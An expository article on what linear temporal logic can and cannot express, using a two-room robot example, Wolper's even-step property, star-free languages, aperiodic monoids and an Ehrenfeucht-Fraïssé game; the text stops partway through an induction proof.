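# What linear temporal logic can and cannot say about a task: star-free languages, parity and the specification of agent objectives

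## Traces, temporal operators and star-free languages

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to the "and", "or" and "not" of propositional logic. LTL can express a requirement like "every request gets an answer" as a one-line formula with one exact meaning, and a computer can check a program or a robot against it. Chip designers have used LTL and its descendants since the 1990s. More recently, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, have used LTL formulas to define the agent's task.

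Linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express some simple tasks, such as requiring a robot to press a button an even number of times. A machine with two states can check this by switching between "even so far" and "odd so far" at each press, but no LTL formula is true on exactly the right runs. Yet LTL can express other tasks that look at least as much like counting. Explaining this limit requires first defining what a formula describes and when it is true.

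### A robot, two rooms and a button

Imagine a robot in a building with two rooms, A and B, that both open onto an exit. Room A has a button, and pressing it means that a parcel is waiting in room B. Time moves in steps, and at each step we track four yes-or-no facts: the robot is in room A (`inA`), it is in room B (`inB`), it is at the exit (`exit`), and it is pressing the button (`press`). Such facts are called atomic propositions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the simplest yes-or-no observations one can make of a system's state.

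The robot's full state contains much more, such as joint angles and battery charge. A labelling function discards all that and maps each state to the set of atomic propositions true in it. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms and drones. If L is the labelling function, a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … becomes the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, which is called the trace of the run. LTL formulas are about traces only, so two runs with the same trace satisfy the same formulas, even if the robot moved its arm differently. Choosing the propositions is therefore a good part of specification, and it happens before anyone writes a formula. If the designer left out a proposition for the battery, no formula can mention the battery.

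Four propositions give sixteen possible labels, but the layout of the building allows only {`inA`}, {`inA`, `press`}, {`inB`} and {`exit`}. We can treat these four labels as the letters of an alphabet and a trace as a word over it, so the theory of formal languages applies to traces.

Traces in LTL are infinite. If a task ends, as when a robot leaves the building and stops, its trace can be made infinite by repeating the last label for ever. The use of infinite traces goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which dealt mainly with software such as operating systems, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". LTLf has the same syntax but is interpreted over finite traces, and *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a tool for formalising specifications, targets this variant.

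### What the operators mean

An atomic proposition is a formula, and so is `true`. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are `¬φ` (not φ), `φ ∧ ψ` (φ and ψ), `X φ` ("next φ") and `φ U ψ` ("φ until ψ"). All other operators are abbreviations, including "or" and the arrow `φ → ψ`, which is false only when φ is true and ψ is false.

A formula is true or false at a position in a trace, and the position plays the part of "now". The definitions below are those of Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, with steps numbered from 0:

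- An atomic proposition `p` holds at step i when p belongs to the label of step i.
- `X φ` holds at step i when φ holds at step i + 1.
- `φ U ψ` holds at step i when there is some step j ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- `F φ` ("eventually φ") abbreviates `true U φ`. It holds at step i when φ holds at some step j ≥ i.
- `G φ` ("always φ") abbreviates `¬F ¬φ`. It holds at step i when φ holds at every step j ≥ i.

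A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0.

Papers differ on two details of these definitions. First, the present counts here as part of the future, so `F exit` is true of a robot already standing at the exit. Second, "until" requires ψ to hold eventually, so `φ U ψ` is false if ψ never holds, even if φ holds for ever. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, writes U for a weaker operator that is also true when φ holds for ever, and gets the stronger one by adding `F ψ` as a separate condition. Hans Kamp, whose 1968 thesis introduced "until" to temporal logic, used a strict version in which ψ has to come later than now. The strict version makes a separate "next" operator unnecessary, because "false until ψ" is true only if no step lies between now and ψ, which puts ψ at the next step. In Vardi's version, ψ may already hold now, so the logic needs X as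 a separate operator. Anyone who copies a formula from one paper to another has to check which "until" it uses.

Until also obeys an unrolling law:

`φ U ψ` is equivalent to `ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))`

The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. This makes LTL practical to monitor. Instead of storing the whole past, a monitoring program only has to carry forward the open obligations, meaning the formulas that the rest of the run must still satisfy. These all come from parts of the original formula, so there are finitely many combinations of them.

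### Five tasks and one evaluation

Most everyday tasks translate quickly.

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reach the exit | `F exit` |
| Never enter room B | `G ¬inB` |
| Visit room B first and the exit after it | `(¬exit U inB) ∧ F exit` |
| Answer every press with a visit to room B | `G(press → F inB)` |
| Patrol both rooms for ever | `GF inA ∧ GF inB` |

The formula in the third line of the table includes "not at the exit until in room B" to rule out a robot that goes to the exit first, then to room B, and then back to the exit. That robot would satisfy the formula many people would write, `F(inB ∧ F exit)`, which means "at some point the robot is in B, and from then on it eventually reaches the exit".

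The fourth formula is Pnueli's pattern for an operating system that must respond to every request. A single visit to room B can count for any number of earlier presses, since the formula only requires some visit after each press.

In the fifth, the order of the two operators matters. `GF inA` holds when, at every step, the robot is in room A or will be there later, so it is there infinitely often. With the operators swapped, `FG inA` holds when the robot stays in room A forever from some point on.

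Tasks can be combined with "and". In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot has to visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever that room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. In their example trace, the robot starts in the storage room, is in the first office at step 6, in the second at step 16, back in the first at step 26, and so on, and it visits the break room at some point. The conference room condition is `G(busy → ¬conference)`. The survey's figure omits the brackets, which changes the meaning. By the usual convention, `G busy → ¬conference` means "if the conference room is busy forever, then the robot is not in it at step 0", which is a much weaker condition.

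One evaluates a formula from the inside out. Suppose the robot presses the button at step 1, goes to room B at step 3, returns to room A and presses again at step 4, and then leaves for good.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | `inA` | `inA`, `press` | `inA` | `inB` | `inA`, `press` | `exit` |
| `F inB` | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| `press → F inB` | true | true | true | true | false | true |
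| `G(press → F inB)` | false | false | false | false | false | true |

The robot's last visit to room B is at step 3, so `F inB` is true through step 3 and false afterwards. The implication can fail only at a press. It holds at the press at step 1 but fails at the press at step 4. "Always" requires the implication to hold at the current step and every later one, so this one failure makes the last row false from step 0 through step 4. The formula is true from step 5 on because there are no more presses, but satisfaction depends on step 0, where it is false. Without the second press, the last row would be true throughout.

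### What it takes to express a task

A task here is the set of traces that count as doing it right. Vardi writes models(φ) for the set of traces that satisfy φ. A formula φ expresses a task when models(φ) equals the task, so that φ is true on all the right traces and false on all the others.

As a version of "answer every press", the formula `G(press → X inB)` is too strict. It requires the robot to be in room B at the next step, so it fails if the robot takes two steps to get there. The formula `F inB` holds on the trace in the table above, where it should fail because the second press goes unanswered. It also fails on a trace where the robot never presses the button and never visits room B, even though that trace breaks no rule.

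The same finite formula must also work for every trace. "The robot reaches the exit" means that the robot is there at step 0, or at step 1, or at step 2, and so on without end. LTL has an operator, F, that replaces this endless list of alternatives. It has no operator for some other endless lists, and writing out only the first thousand alternatives would express a different task.

This notion of expressing is stricter than a designer sometimes needs, but the uses of LTL depend on it. In verification, a system satisfies a formula when every trace it can produce is in models(φ). In reinforcement learning, Cloete and colleagues train the agent to maximise the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. In either case, if the formula is true on some wrong traces, a system that produces only those traces counts as fully correct.

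### Automata and regular expressions

Finding out which tasks LTL can express requires an independent way of describing sets of traces, usually finite automata. A finite automaton has finitely many states, including a starting state and some accepting states, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next input letter. It accepts a finite word if it is in an accepting state when the word ends, and the set of words it accepts is its language. A set of finite words is a regular language if it is the language of some finite automaton.

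Let `a` stand for a step with a press and `b` for a step without one. An automaton for "no press ever" needs two states. It starts in an accepting state and stays there as long as it reads `b`. At the first `a` it moves to a second, non-accepting state, which it never leaves.

Regular expressions describe the same languages by building them up from single letters. The operations are union (a word from this set or that one), concatenation (a word from this set followed by a word from that one) and the Kleene star, which allows any number of repetitions, including none. The language of the automaton above is `b*`. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) also includes complement, "every word that is not in this set", among the operations. When the star is available, complement doesn't add any new languages, because swapping the accepting and non-accepting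 states of a language's automaton gives an automaton for the complement.

Infinite traces have no end, so an automaton needs another way to accept them. In 1962 the logician Julius Richard Büchi proposed that an automaton accepts an infinite word if some run over the word visits accepting states infinitely often. Vardi's example is a two-state automaton for "infinitely many 1s", which moves to its accepting state whenever it reads a 1 and leaves it whenever it reads a 0. The sets of infinite words that Büchi automata accept are called the omega-regular languages. Expressions for these languages need one further operation, infinite repetition, written ω. For example, `(b* a)^ω` is the set of infinite words with infinitely many `a`s.

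Manganaris and colleagues draw such a machine for the office patrol formula. It passes through three states in turn as the robot visits the first office and then the second. Each completed round returns it to the accepting state, so a robot that patrols forever takes it there infinitely often. Every LTL formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton. *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* (Vardi, 2025), a talk on the logic's history, describes how the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. The reverse translation is not always possible, because some Büchi automata correspond to no LTL formula.

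### Doing without the star

The star-free languages are the regular languages that one can build from single letters and the empty set using union, concatenation and complement, but not the star. Of these three operations, only complement can produce an infinite language from finite ones.

The name misleads at first, because many languages that one would naturally write with a star turn out to be star-free. The language `b*` is the standard example. Over the alphabet of `a` and `b`, the construction goes like this:

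1. Start with the empty set, `∅`, which contains no words.
2. Its complement, `∅ᶜ`, contains all words.
3. Put an `a` between two copies of it. The result, `∅ᶜ a ∅ᶜ`, is the set of words in which some `a` occurs.
4. Take the complement again. `(∅ᶜ a ∅ᶜ)ᶜ` is the set of words in which no `a` occurs, and that is `b*`.

The LTL formula for the same condition, `G ¬press`, is equivalent to `¬F press`, because `G` is defined as `¬F¬` and the two adjacent negations cancel. The subformula `F press` ("some press occurs") corresponds to `∅ᶜ a ∅ᶜ`, and the negation corresponds to the outer complement.

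Longer tasks can be expressed the same way. A third letter, `c`, marks the steps that the robot spends in room B. A finite run breaks the rule "answer every press" if it contains an `a` with no `c` after it. The words without a `c` are `(∅ᶜ c ∅ᶜ)ᶜ`, so the runs that break the rule are `∅ᶜ a (∅ᶜ c ∅ᶜ)ᶜ`. The task is the complement of that set, `(∅ᶜ a (∅ᶜ c ∅ᶜ)ᶜ)ᶜ`, which is hard to read but contains no star.

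For infinite traces, the construction starts from the set of all infinite words and allows union, complement and prefixing with a star-free set of finite words. For example, the words with no `a` from some point on are those made of a finite word followed by an infinite word without an `a`. The complement is the set of words with infinitely many `a`s, just as `GF press` is short for `¬F ¬F press`. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) characterises these languages as the omega-regular ones that are "counter-free", which roughly means that an automaton can recognise them without counting repetitions round a cycle.

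LTL expresses exactly the star-free languages. Vardi explains this for infinite traces, and *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) states it for finite words, using LTL with past operators added. The example of an even number of button presses will illustrate why.

### From tense logic to programs

Arthur Prior, a philosopher interested in free will and divine foreknowledge, developed temporal logic in the 1950s, with operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past". In 1968 Kamp proved that a temporal logic with strict "until" and its mirror image "since" can express exactly what first-order logic can express about points in time, in sentences such as "for every moment there is a later moment at which p holds". Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977. His logic had only F and G, and although he wrote about programs, he listed "Robot driving programs" among the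 systems his framework covered. In 1980 Dov Gabbay, Pnueli, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi added "until" in *On the temporal analysis of fairness* and stated that this made the language "expressively complete".

In *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem*, Rabinovich (2014) makes explicit that completeness here is relative to first-order logic: a temporal logic is expressively complete for first-order logic if every first-order formula about a moment in time has a temporal equivalent. First-order logic can quantify over moments but not over sets of moments, which would let it define all the omega-regular languages. The computer scientist Albert Meyer remarked that the 1980 result made LTL "theoretically uninteresting", since the logic added nothing to first-order logic. Vardi considers that too pessimistic, and the difference in computational complexity supports him. Deciding whether any trace satisfies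 a given LTL formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, while the time needed to decide the same question for first-order sentences is not bounded by any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Wolper complained in 1983 that the term "expressively complete" was "ill-chosen", at least for computer science. Programmers care about some properties of runs that are easy to write as regular expressions but that no LTL formula expresses. His simple example was the property that a proposition is true at every even step.

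## A condition that must hold at every even step

Wolper's property `even(p)` requires `p` to be true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and allows it to be true or false at the odd steps. His motive was that a program may have to check a condition once every so many steps. Suppose a controller must read a temperature sensor at every even step, and let `p` mean "the controller is reading the sensor". Extra readings at odd steps do no harm, so the specification should allow them.

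As a regular expression, the property is `(p true)^ω`, where `true` stands for any step. A checking program needs one bit of memory. It flips the bit at every step and raises an alarm if `p` is false while the bit is "even". LTL cannot express the property, a result that Wolper, Vardi and Sistla (1983), in *Reasoning about Infinite Computation Paths*, attribute to work Wolper published in 1981.

### Formulas that come close

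The first formula that comes to mind makes `p` alternate:

`p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p)`

Wolper considers this formula and rejects it because it is false on the trace where `p` is always true. That trace should satisfy the requirement, since a controller that reads the sensor at every step has also read it at every even step. The formula expresses a stricter task, in which `p` holds at the even steps and at no others. *Formal verification* (2026), a university exercise sheet, covers both tasks. Students write a formula for "precisely at every even step", then learn that no LTL formula expresses "at all even steps", which leaves the odd steps free.

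A second attempt drops the ban on extra readings and only carries `p` forward two steps at a time:

`p ∧ G(p → XX p)`

Whenever this formula is true, `p` holds at every even step, because `p` at step 0 forces `p` at step 2, which forces it at step 4, and so on. But "always" applies the rule at odd steps too. If the controller takes an extra reading at step 1, the formula requires another at every later odd step. A trace with `p` at step 1 but not at step 3 therefore makes the formula false, even if `p` holds at every even step.

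One could also err on the generous side and require only that `p` is never absent twice in a row:

`p ∧ G(p ∨ X p)`

This formula is true on every trace where `p` holds at all even steps, because any two neighbouring steps include an even one. It is also true on some traces that violate the condition, such as the one where `p` is false only at step 2.

| Trace | Satisfies `even(p)`? | Alternation | `p ∧ G(p → XX p)` | `p ∧ G(p ∨ X p)` |
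|---|---|---|---|---|
| `p` at every step | yes | false | true | true |
| `p` at the even steps only | yes | true | true | true |
| `p` at the even steps and at step 1 | yes | false | false | true |
| `p` at every step except step 2 | no | false | false | true |

Strict alternation is expressible because `p` marks exactly the even steps. Once extra readings are allowed, `p` can hold at odd steps too. In a long stretch where `p` holds at every step, the even steps have the same labels as the odd ones, and a formula can use only the labels to distinguish them. The three failed attempts don't prove that the condition is inexpressible, since a cleverer or much longer formula might still work. Wolper's proof rules out every formula, using traces that consist almost entirely of such stretches.

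### The theorem and its proof

With steps numbered from 0, let Tᵢ be the trace in which `p` fails at step i and holds at every other step. For example, T₂ runs `p`, `p`, not `p`, `p`, `p`, and so on. If the formula mentions other propositions, let them be false throughout.

Removing the first step of T₅ leaves T₄, doing the same to T₄ leaves T₃, and so on down to T₀. Removing the first step of T₀ leaves the trace where `p` always holds. This matters because the value of a formula at a later step of a trace is its value on the part of the trace that starts at that step.

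The theorem is that an LTL formula containing n "next" operators has the same truth value on every Tᵢ with i greater than n.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. We assume the claim for φ and ψ and derive it for the formulas built from them. In each case below, n is the number of "next" operators in the whole formula. φ and ψ each contain at most n of them, so by assumption each has the same value on all Tᵢ with i > n.

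- Atom. The formula `p` depends only on step 0. If i > 0, then `p` holds there, so `p` is true on every such Tᵢ. Any other proposition is false on all of them.
- Boolean. If φ and ψ each have one fixed value on all the traces with i > n, then so do `¬φ` and `φ ∧ ψ`.
- Always. `G φ` is true on Tᵢ when φ is true on Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁, …, T₀ and on the trace where `p` always holds. By assumption, φ has the same value on all the traces in this list from Tᵢ down to Tₙ₊₁, so they amount to a single condition. Hence `G φ` is true on Tᵢ exactly when φ is true on Tₙ₊₁ and `G φ` is true on Tₙ. That condition does not mention i.
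- Next. `X φ` is true on Tᵢ exactly when φ is true on Tᵢ₋₁. One of the n "next" operators is the outermost one, so φ contains only n − 1. If i > n, then i − 1 > n − 1, and the assumption applies to φ on Tᵢ₋₁.
- Until. By the unrolling law, `φ U ψ` is true on Tᵢ when ψ is true on Tᵢ, or when φ is true on Tᵢ and `φ U ψ` is true on Tᵢ₋₁. On the traces with i > n, both φ and ψ have fixed values. If ψ is true on them, `φ U ψ` is true on all of them. If both are false, it is false on all of them. If φ is true and ψ is false, then `φ U ψ` has the same value on Tᵢ as on Tᵢ₋₁, which has the same value as Tᵢ₋₂, and so on down to Tₙ. All the traces with i > n then share whatever value `φ U ψ` has on Tₙ.

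These cases cover the whole language. The case for "always" is not strictly needed, because "always" is an abbreviation in the definitions used here. It is included because Wolper treats "always" as a basic operator and because it is easier to follow than "until". The last case uses only one property of "until", the unrolling law. Wolper's weaker "until" obeys the same law, so the proof works for either version.

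### Two "next" operators

The second failed formula, `p ∧ G(p → XX p)`, contains two "next" operators, so the theorem implies that its value stays the same from T₃ onwards. The table builds the formula up from its parts.

| Formula | T₀ | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ | T₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| `X p` | true | false | true | true | true | true |
| `XX p` | true | true | false | true | true | true |
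| `p → XX p` | true | true | false | true | true | true |
| `G(p → XX p)` | true | true | false | false | false | false |
| `p ∧ G(p → XX p)` | false | true | false | false | false | false |
| `even(p)` | false | true | false | true | false | true |

Each "next" shifts the row above it one place to the right, so the values become constant one place later. The row for `p` is constant from T₁, the row for `X p` from T₂ and the row for `XX p` from T₃. No other operator can delay this. "Always" can make the values constant sooner, as it does here, because the false entry under T₂ makes every later entry false.

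The row for `even(p)` never becomes constant. Tᵢ satisfies the property when its one gap is at an odd step, so the values alternate forever. The formula in the table gives the right answer up to T₂ and the wrong one at T₃. Another formula, `p ∧ XX p`, has two "next" operators and first fails at T₄. It is true on T₃ and every later trace, but T₄ violates the property because `p` is missing at step 4.

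Suppose some formula expresses `even(p)`, and let n be the number of "next" operators in it. Take any odd i greater than n. Tᵢ satisfies the property and Tᵢ₊₁ violates it, but the formula has the same value on both, so it gives the wrong value on one of them. Therefore no formula expresses `even(p)`. Any candidate with n "next" operators gives the wrong value on every second trace from Tₙ₊₁ on.

### Every m-th step

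The same argument shows that LTL cannot express the requirement of a sensor reading at every third step, or every hundredth. Wolper's corollary is that for any m of at least 2, no LTL formula expresses "`p` is true at steps 0, m, 2m and so on". For a formula with n "next" operators, we can choose k so that km − 1 is greater than n. The formula then has the same value on the trace whose only gap is at step km − 1 and the trace whose only gap is at step km. But the first trace meets the requirement, because km − 1 is not a multiple of m, and the second does not.

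For example, with m = 5 and n = 2, k = 1 is enough. T₄ satisfies the requirement because `p` holds at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on, while T₅ violates it. The argument fails for m = 1 because every number is then a multiple of m, so both traces violate the requirement. This is expected, since LTL can express "`p` at every step" as `G p`.

The last lines of the printed proof appear to swap the two traces. According to them, the property holds for the trace with km steps of `p` before the gap and fails for the one with km − 1. But the corollary numbers its states from 0, so km steps of `p` occupy steps 0 to km − 1 and the gap falls at step km, where `p` is required. The slip probably comes from the theorem, which counts from 1 and describes the gap after i steps as "state i + 1". The argument still works, since it only needs one of the traces to satisfy the requirement and the other to violate it.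 Kučera and Strejček (2005), in *The stuttering principle revisited*, reprove the case m = 2 with the traces the right way round, with a gap allowed at step 2n + 1 but not at step 2n + 2. MPRI's *Solutions to TD7* (2025), from a course on verification, also has the traces the right way round.

### How long a formula would have to be

Their version also gives a tighter bound. Wolper counts every "next" in a formula, whereas Kučera and Strejček count only how deeply they are nested. The formula `p ∧ XX p ∧ XXXX p` contains six, nested at most four deep. The original theorem shows that its value is constant on Tᵢ for i greater than 6. The newer one shows this for i greater than 4, which is where the value actually becomes constant. The nesting depth of "until" operators does not affect either bound.

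Even a bounded version of the task needs a deeply nested formula. Suppose the controller's designer wants a formula that gives the right answer for a gap anywhere up to step 1000. It has to be true on T₉₉₉ and false on T₁₀₀₀, so it needs at least 999 nested "next" operators. The obvious formula, `p ∧ XX(p ∧ XX(p ∧ …))`, uses 1,000, so a cleverer one could save at most one level of nesting. Doubling the bound roughly doubles the length of the formula, while the one-bit checking program stays the same size however long the run is.

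### Close relatives, and what the proof leaves out

LTL also cannot express some requirements related to `even(p)`. One is that `p` is missing at some even step, because negating a formula for that would give a formula for `even(p)`. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) mentions another, that a proposition eventually holds at an odd position. If the proposition is "the controller is not reading the sensor", this requirement is true on Tᵢ exactly when i is odd, so its truth value alternates as before.

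LTL also cannot express "the run has an even number of steps" for finite runs. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, consider finite traces whose steps all have the same label, so that only the length can vary. An LTL formula whose temporal operators are nested n deep is either true on all such traces longer than n or false on all of them, so it cannot distinguish even lengths from odd ones beyond n.

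Some natural additions to LTL still do not let it express the even-step condition. Operators that refer to the past, such as "yesterday" and "since", add no expressive power to LTL, a result that Vardi attributes to Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck (1985). *Taming Past LTL and Flat Counter Systems* (2012) proves a repetition theorem directly for the logic with past operators. TPTL, which extends LTL with clocks, also cannot express a timed variant of the condition, although a monitor can detect violations of it while the system runs. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) uses this variant to show that a richer logic can express more than TPTL. LTL can express the even-step condition if it is given a way to keep track of even and odd steps, such as a hidden proposition that alternates or the grammar-based operators that Wolper later defined.

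The theorem can also show that LTL cannot express certain other tasks, but it cannot show that LTL can express a task. If a task's truth value keeps changing along T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without end, no LTL formula expresses the task. If the value eventually stops changing, LTL may or may not be able to express it. For example, the requirement that the controller skip its reading an even number of times in total is false on every Tᵢ, because each contains exactly one skipped reading. Other traces are needed to decide whether LTL can express this requirement.

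Boker and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which they describe as folklore. They repeat any finite block of steps, rather than a single step with `p`, between any beginning and any continuation. A formula with nesting depth n has the same value for every number of repetitions greater than n. The depth must include "until" as well as "next", because nested "until" operators can count blocks whose steps differ. For example, `F(inA ∧ F(inB ∧ F(inA ∧ F inB)))` contains no "next", but it is true only if the robot goes from room A to room B at least twice.

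Kučera and Strejček work out exactly how much repetition is needed. Suppose a formula nests "until" m deep and "next" n deep. Deleting a block of j steps from a trace leaves the formula's value unchanged if the next m·j − m + 1 + n steps continue the same repeating pattern. When j is 1, the terms with m cancel and n + 1 further copies are enough, which is why only "next" counted in the case of the sensor. They also prove that an omega-regular language has an LTL formula exactly when, for some m and n, deleting or inserting such blocks never moves a trace into or out of the language.

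## An even number of button presses and the theorem that excludes it

The sensor condition ties readings to the clock, but other tasks count events whenever they happen. Suppose each press of the robot's button also flips a warning light, and the robot must leave the light as it found it. So it must press the button an even number of times, possibly zero, with any number of other steps in between. Wolper's traces cannot settle whether LTL can express this task, but a theorem that Schützenberger, Kamp, McNaughton and Papert proved in parts between 1965 and 1971 settles the question for this and every other regular language.

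We start with finite runs, where `a` again stands for a step with a press and `b` for a step without one. The two-state machine for the task switches between "even" and "odd" at each `a` and keeps its state at each `b`. It starts in "even", its only accepting state. The matching regular expression is `(b* a b* a)* b*`.

### What a press does to the machine

The effect of a word on this automaton is the function that takes each state to the state the automaton reaches after reading the word. The word `b` leaves both states unchanged. The word `a` swaps them, and `aa` swaps them twice, which leaves them unchanged. Every word with an even number of presses leaves the states unchanged and every word with an odd number swaps them, so there are only two effects.

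The effect of `uv` is the effect of `u` followed by the effect of `v`. This operation is associative, and a set with an associative operation and a neutral element is a monoid. The syntactic monoid of a language is the monoid of effects that words have on the language's smallest deterministic automaton. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, also characterise it without using the automaton. Two words have the same effect exactly when replacing one with the other inside a longer word never changes whether the longer word is in the language. In the light-flipping task, one can replace `a` with `aaa` or `bab` anywhere, but not with `aa`.

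The syntactic monoid has two elements, 1 for "leave" and s for "swap". Since s·s = 1 and 1 changes nothing, it has the same structure as addition modulo 2. It is a group, meaning that every element has an inverse. The inverse of a press is another press, so the powers of "press" alternate between s and 1 forever.

The task "press the button at least once" also has a two-state automaton, with the states "none yet" and "some". A press sends both states to "some", and the other steps change nothing. There are again two effects, 1 and z, but now z·z = z, so every positive power of z is z and no later step can undo a press. *Languages Recognised by Finite Semigroups* (Bojańczyk, 2020) lists every two-element structure with an associative operation, and only two of them have a neutral element. One is the monoid of "an even number of presses" and the other is that of "at least one press". These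 are the two smallest monoids with more than one element, and LTL can express only the second task.

The table lists the powers of "press" in four tasks. Each entry is the smallest number of presses with the same effect as the number at the top of its column.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one press | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least three presses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
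| An even number of presses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An even number, and at least four | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In a finite monoid, the powers of any element eventually repeat in a cycle. The monoid is aperiodic if every such cycle has length one, so that for every element m there is some n with mⁿ = mⁿ⁺¹. The monoids in the first two rows are aperiodic and those in the last two are not. Straubing and Weil prove that a finite monoid is aperiodic exactly when it contains no group with more than one element. The elements on a cycle always form a group, so a cycle longer than one gives a group with more than one element. In the last row, that group consists of the effects of three and four presses, with four presses as the neutral element. Conversely, the powers of any group element other than the neutral one repeatedly return to the neutral element and then leave it, so their cycle is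 longer than one.

The definition uses the smallest automaton because a larger one can contain a cycle that has no effect on what it accepts. For example, an automaton could check "at least one press" with the states "none", "odd" and "even but not zero", accepting in the last two. Each further press swaps the two accepting states, but the swap doesn't change the result, and merging them removes it. The states for the light-flipping task cannot be merged this way. Bojańczyk explains why no other automaton for the task avoids a cycle. The syntactic monoid of a language can be obtained from any finite monoid that recognises the language by keeping part of that monoid and merging some elements. Neither operation can turn an aperiodic monoid into one that contains a nontrivial group. The syntactic monoid for an even number of presses contains such a group, so every finite automaton for the task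 must contain a cycle.

### Four descriptions of the same tasks

The theorem gives four conditions on a set of finite traces and shows that if one of them holds, all of them do:

1. Its syntactic monoid is finite and aperiodic.
2. It is star-free.
3. Some sentence of first-order logic defines it, where the variables stand for steps and the sentence can use the labels of steps and their order.
4. Some LTL formula defines it.

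Schützenberger proved in 1965 that the first two are equivalent. McNaughton and Papert added in 1971 that star-free languages are the first-order definable ones. Kamp had shown in his 1968 thesis that first-order logic and temporal logic are equivalent. The fourth condition applies only to nonempty runs, because the empty run has no first step at which to evaluate an LTL formula.

The monoid of the light-flipping task is a group with two elements, so it is not aperiodic and no LTL formula expresses the task. This conclusion does not require the theorem. On runs in which every step is a press, the number of presses equals the number of steps, and Boker and colleagues gave a direct proof that LTL cannot distinguish even lengths from odd ones. Such a proof only excludes tasks, whereas the theorem also guarantees a formula whenever the monoid is aperiodic, even if nobody has found one. Tesson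 and Thérien, in *Logic Meets Algebra*, point out that the monoid also provides a way to decide whether a given language has a star-free expression or a first-order sentence, which those descriptions do not provide themselves. One can compute the monoid from an automaton and check whether it is aperiodic.

Kamp's result already covered infinite traces, but the other two equivalences needed new proofs, which came later. Ladner and Wolfgang Thomas showed that star-free and first-order definable sets of infinite traces coincide, and Perrin showed the same for star-free and aperiodic sets. Volker Diekert and Paul Gastin prove all of these results together, for finite and infinite traces, in a chapter of *Logic and Automata* (Flum, Grädel and Wilke, 2008). An infinite trace never ends, so it has no effect in the sense used above, but it can be cut into finite blocks that do. For any finite monoid,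 one can choose the cuts so that all blocks after the first have the same effect e, with e·e = e. If s is the effect of the first block, the pair (s, e) stands in for the effect of the whole trace. There are finitely many such pairs, so the infinite case reduces to finite algebra.

### From LTL to first-order logic

LTL can be translated into first-order logic by writing out the definitions of its operators. Each LTL formula becomes a first-order formula with one free variable x for the current step. The proposition `press` becomes `press(x)`. "φ until ψ" takes two quantifiers, one for the step at which ψ holds and one for the steps before it, at which φ holds. "Next φ" becomes "there is a later step with no step in between, and φ holds there".

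An example from Gastin (2025), in *Weighted first-order logic, weighted aperiodic automata, and more*, shows the two notations side by side. With the robot's propositions put in, it requires that after each press the robot stays in room A until it is in room B:

`G(press → X(inA U inB))`

`∀x (press(x) → ∃z (z > x ∧ inB(z) ∧ ∀y (x < y < z → inA(y))))`

Translating an LTL formula into first-order logic requires three variable names, however long the formula is, because each operator relates only the current step, one later step and the steps in between, and the names can then be reused. Since the theorem also gives an equivalent LTL formula for every first-order formula, Diekert and Gastin conclude that three variable names are enough to express every first-order property of traces.

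### Seven presses against eight

Runs in which the robot presses the button at every step are enough to show that first-order logic cannot express the light-flipping task. A first-order sentence expressing the task would have to be true on such runs of even length and false on those of odd length. Logicians compare two such runs with the Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game.

Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, agree on a number of rounds, k, and play a game on the two rows. Spoiler tries to expose a difference between the rows, which Duplicator tries to hide. In each round Spoiler picks a step in either row and Duplicator answers with a step in the other. Duplicator wins if, after k rounds, the chosen steps have the same labels and stand in the same order in both rows.

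Each round of the game corresponds to one level of quantifier nesting. Suppose a sentence that begins "there is a step x such that for every step y …" is true of one word and false of the other. Spoiler picks an x that works in the word where the sentence is true. Duplicator must answer in the other word, where some y refutes any step Duplicator picks. Spoiler picks that y next. Duplicator can always win the k-round game exactly when the two words satisfy the same first-order sentences whose quantifiers nest at most k deep.

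Here is a three-round game on seven presses and eight, with both players choosing well.

| Round | Spoiler picks | Duplicator answers | Where the rows still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4th of the seven | 4th of the eight | 3 presses after it against 4 |
| 2 | 6th of the eight | 6th of the seven | 1 press after it against 2 |
| 3 | 8th of the eight | 7th of the seven | 0 presses in between against 1 |

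Duplicator wins because the chosen steps are in the same order in both rows. Spoiler could have won a fourth round by picking the 7th step in the row of eight. That step lies between the last two chosen steps, and the shorter row has no step between the corresponding two.

For every k, Duplicator can win the k-round game on any two rows that each have at least 2ᵏ − 1 presses. The proof is by induction on k. The case k = 0 is immediate because no moves are played. For k ≥ 1, Spoiler's first pick splits a row into a left part and a right part, and k − 1 rounds remain. We call a part short if it has fewer than 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 presses.

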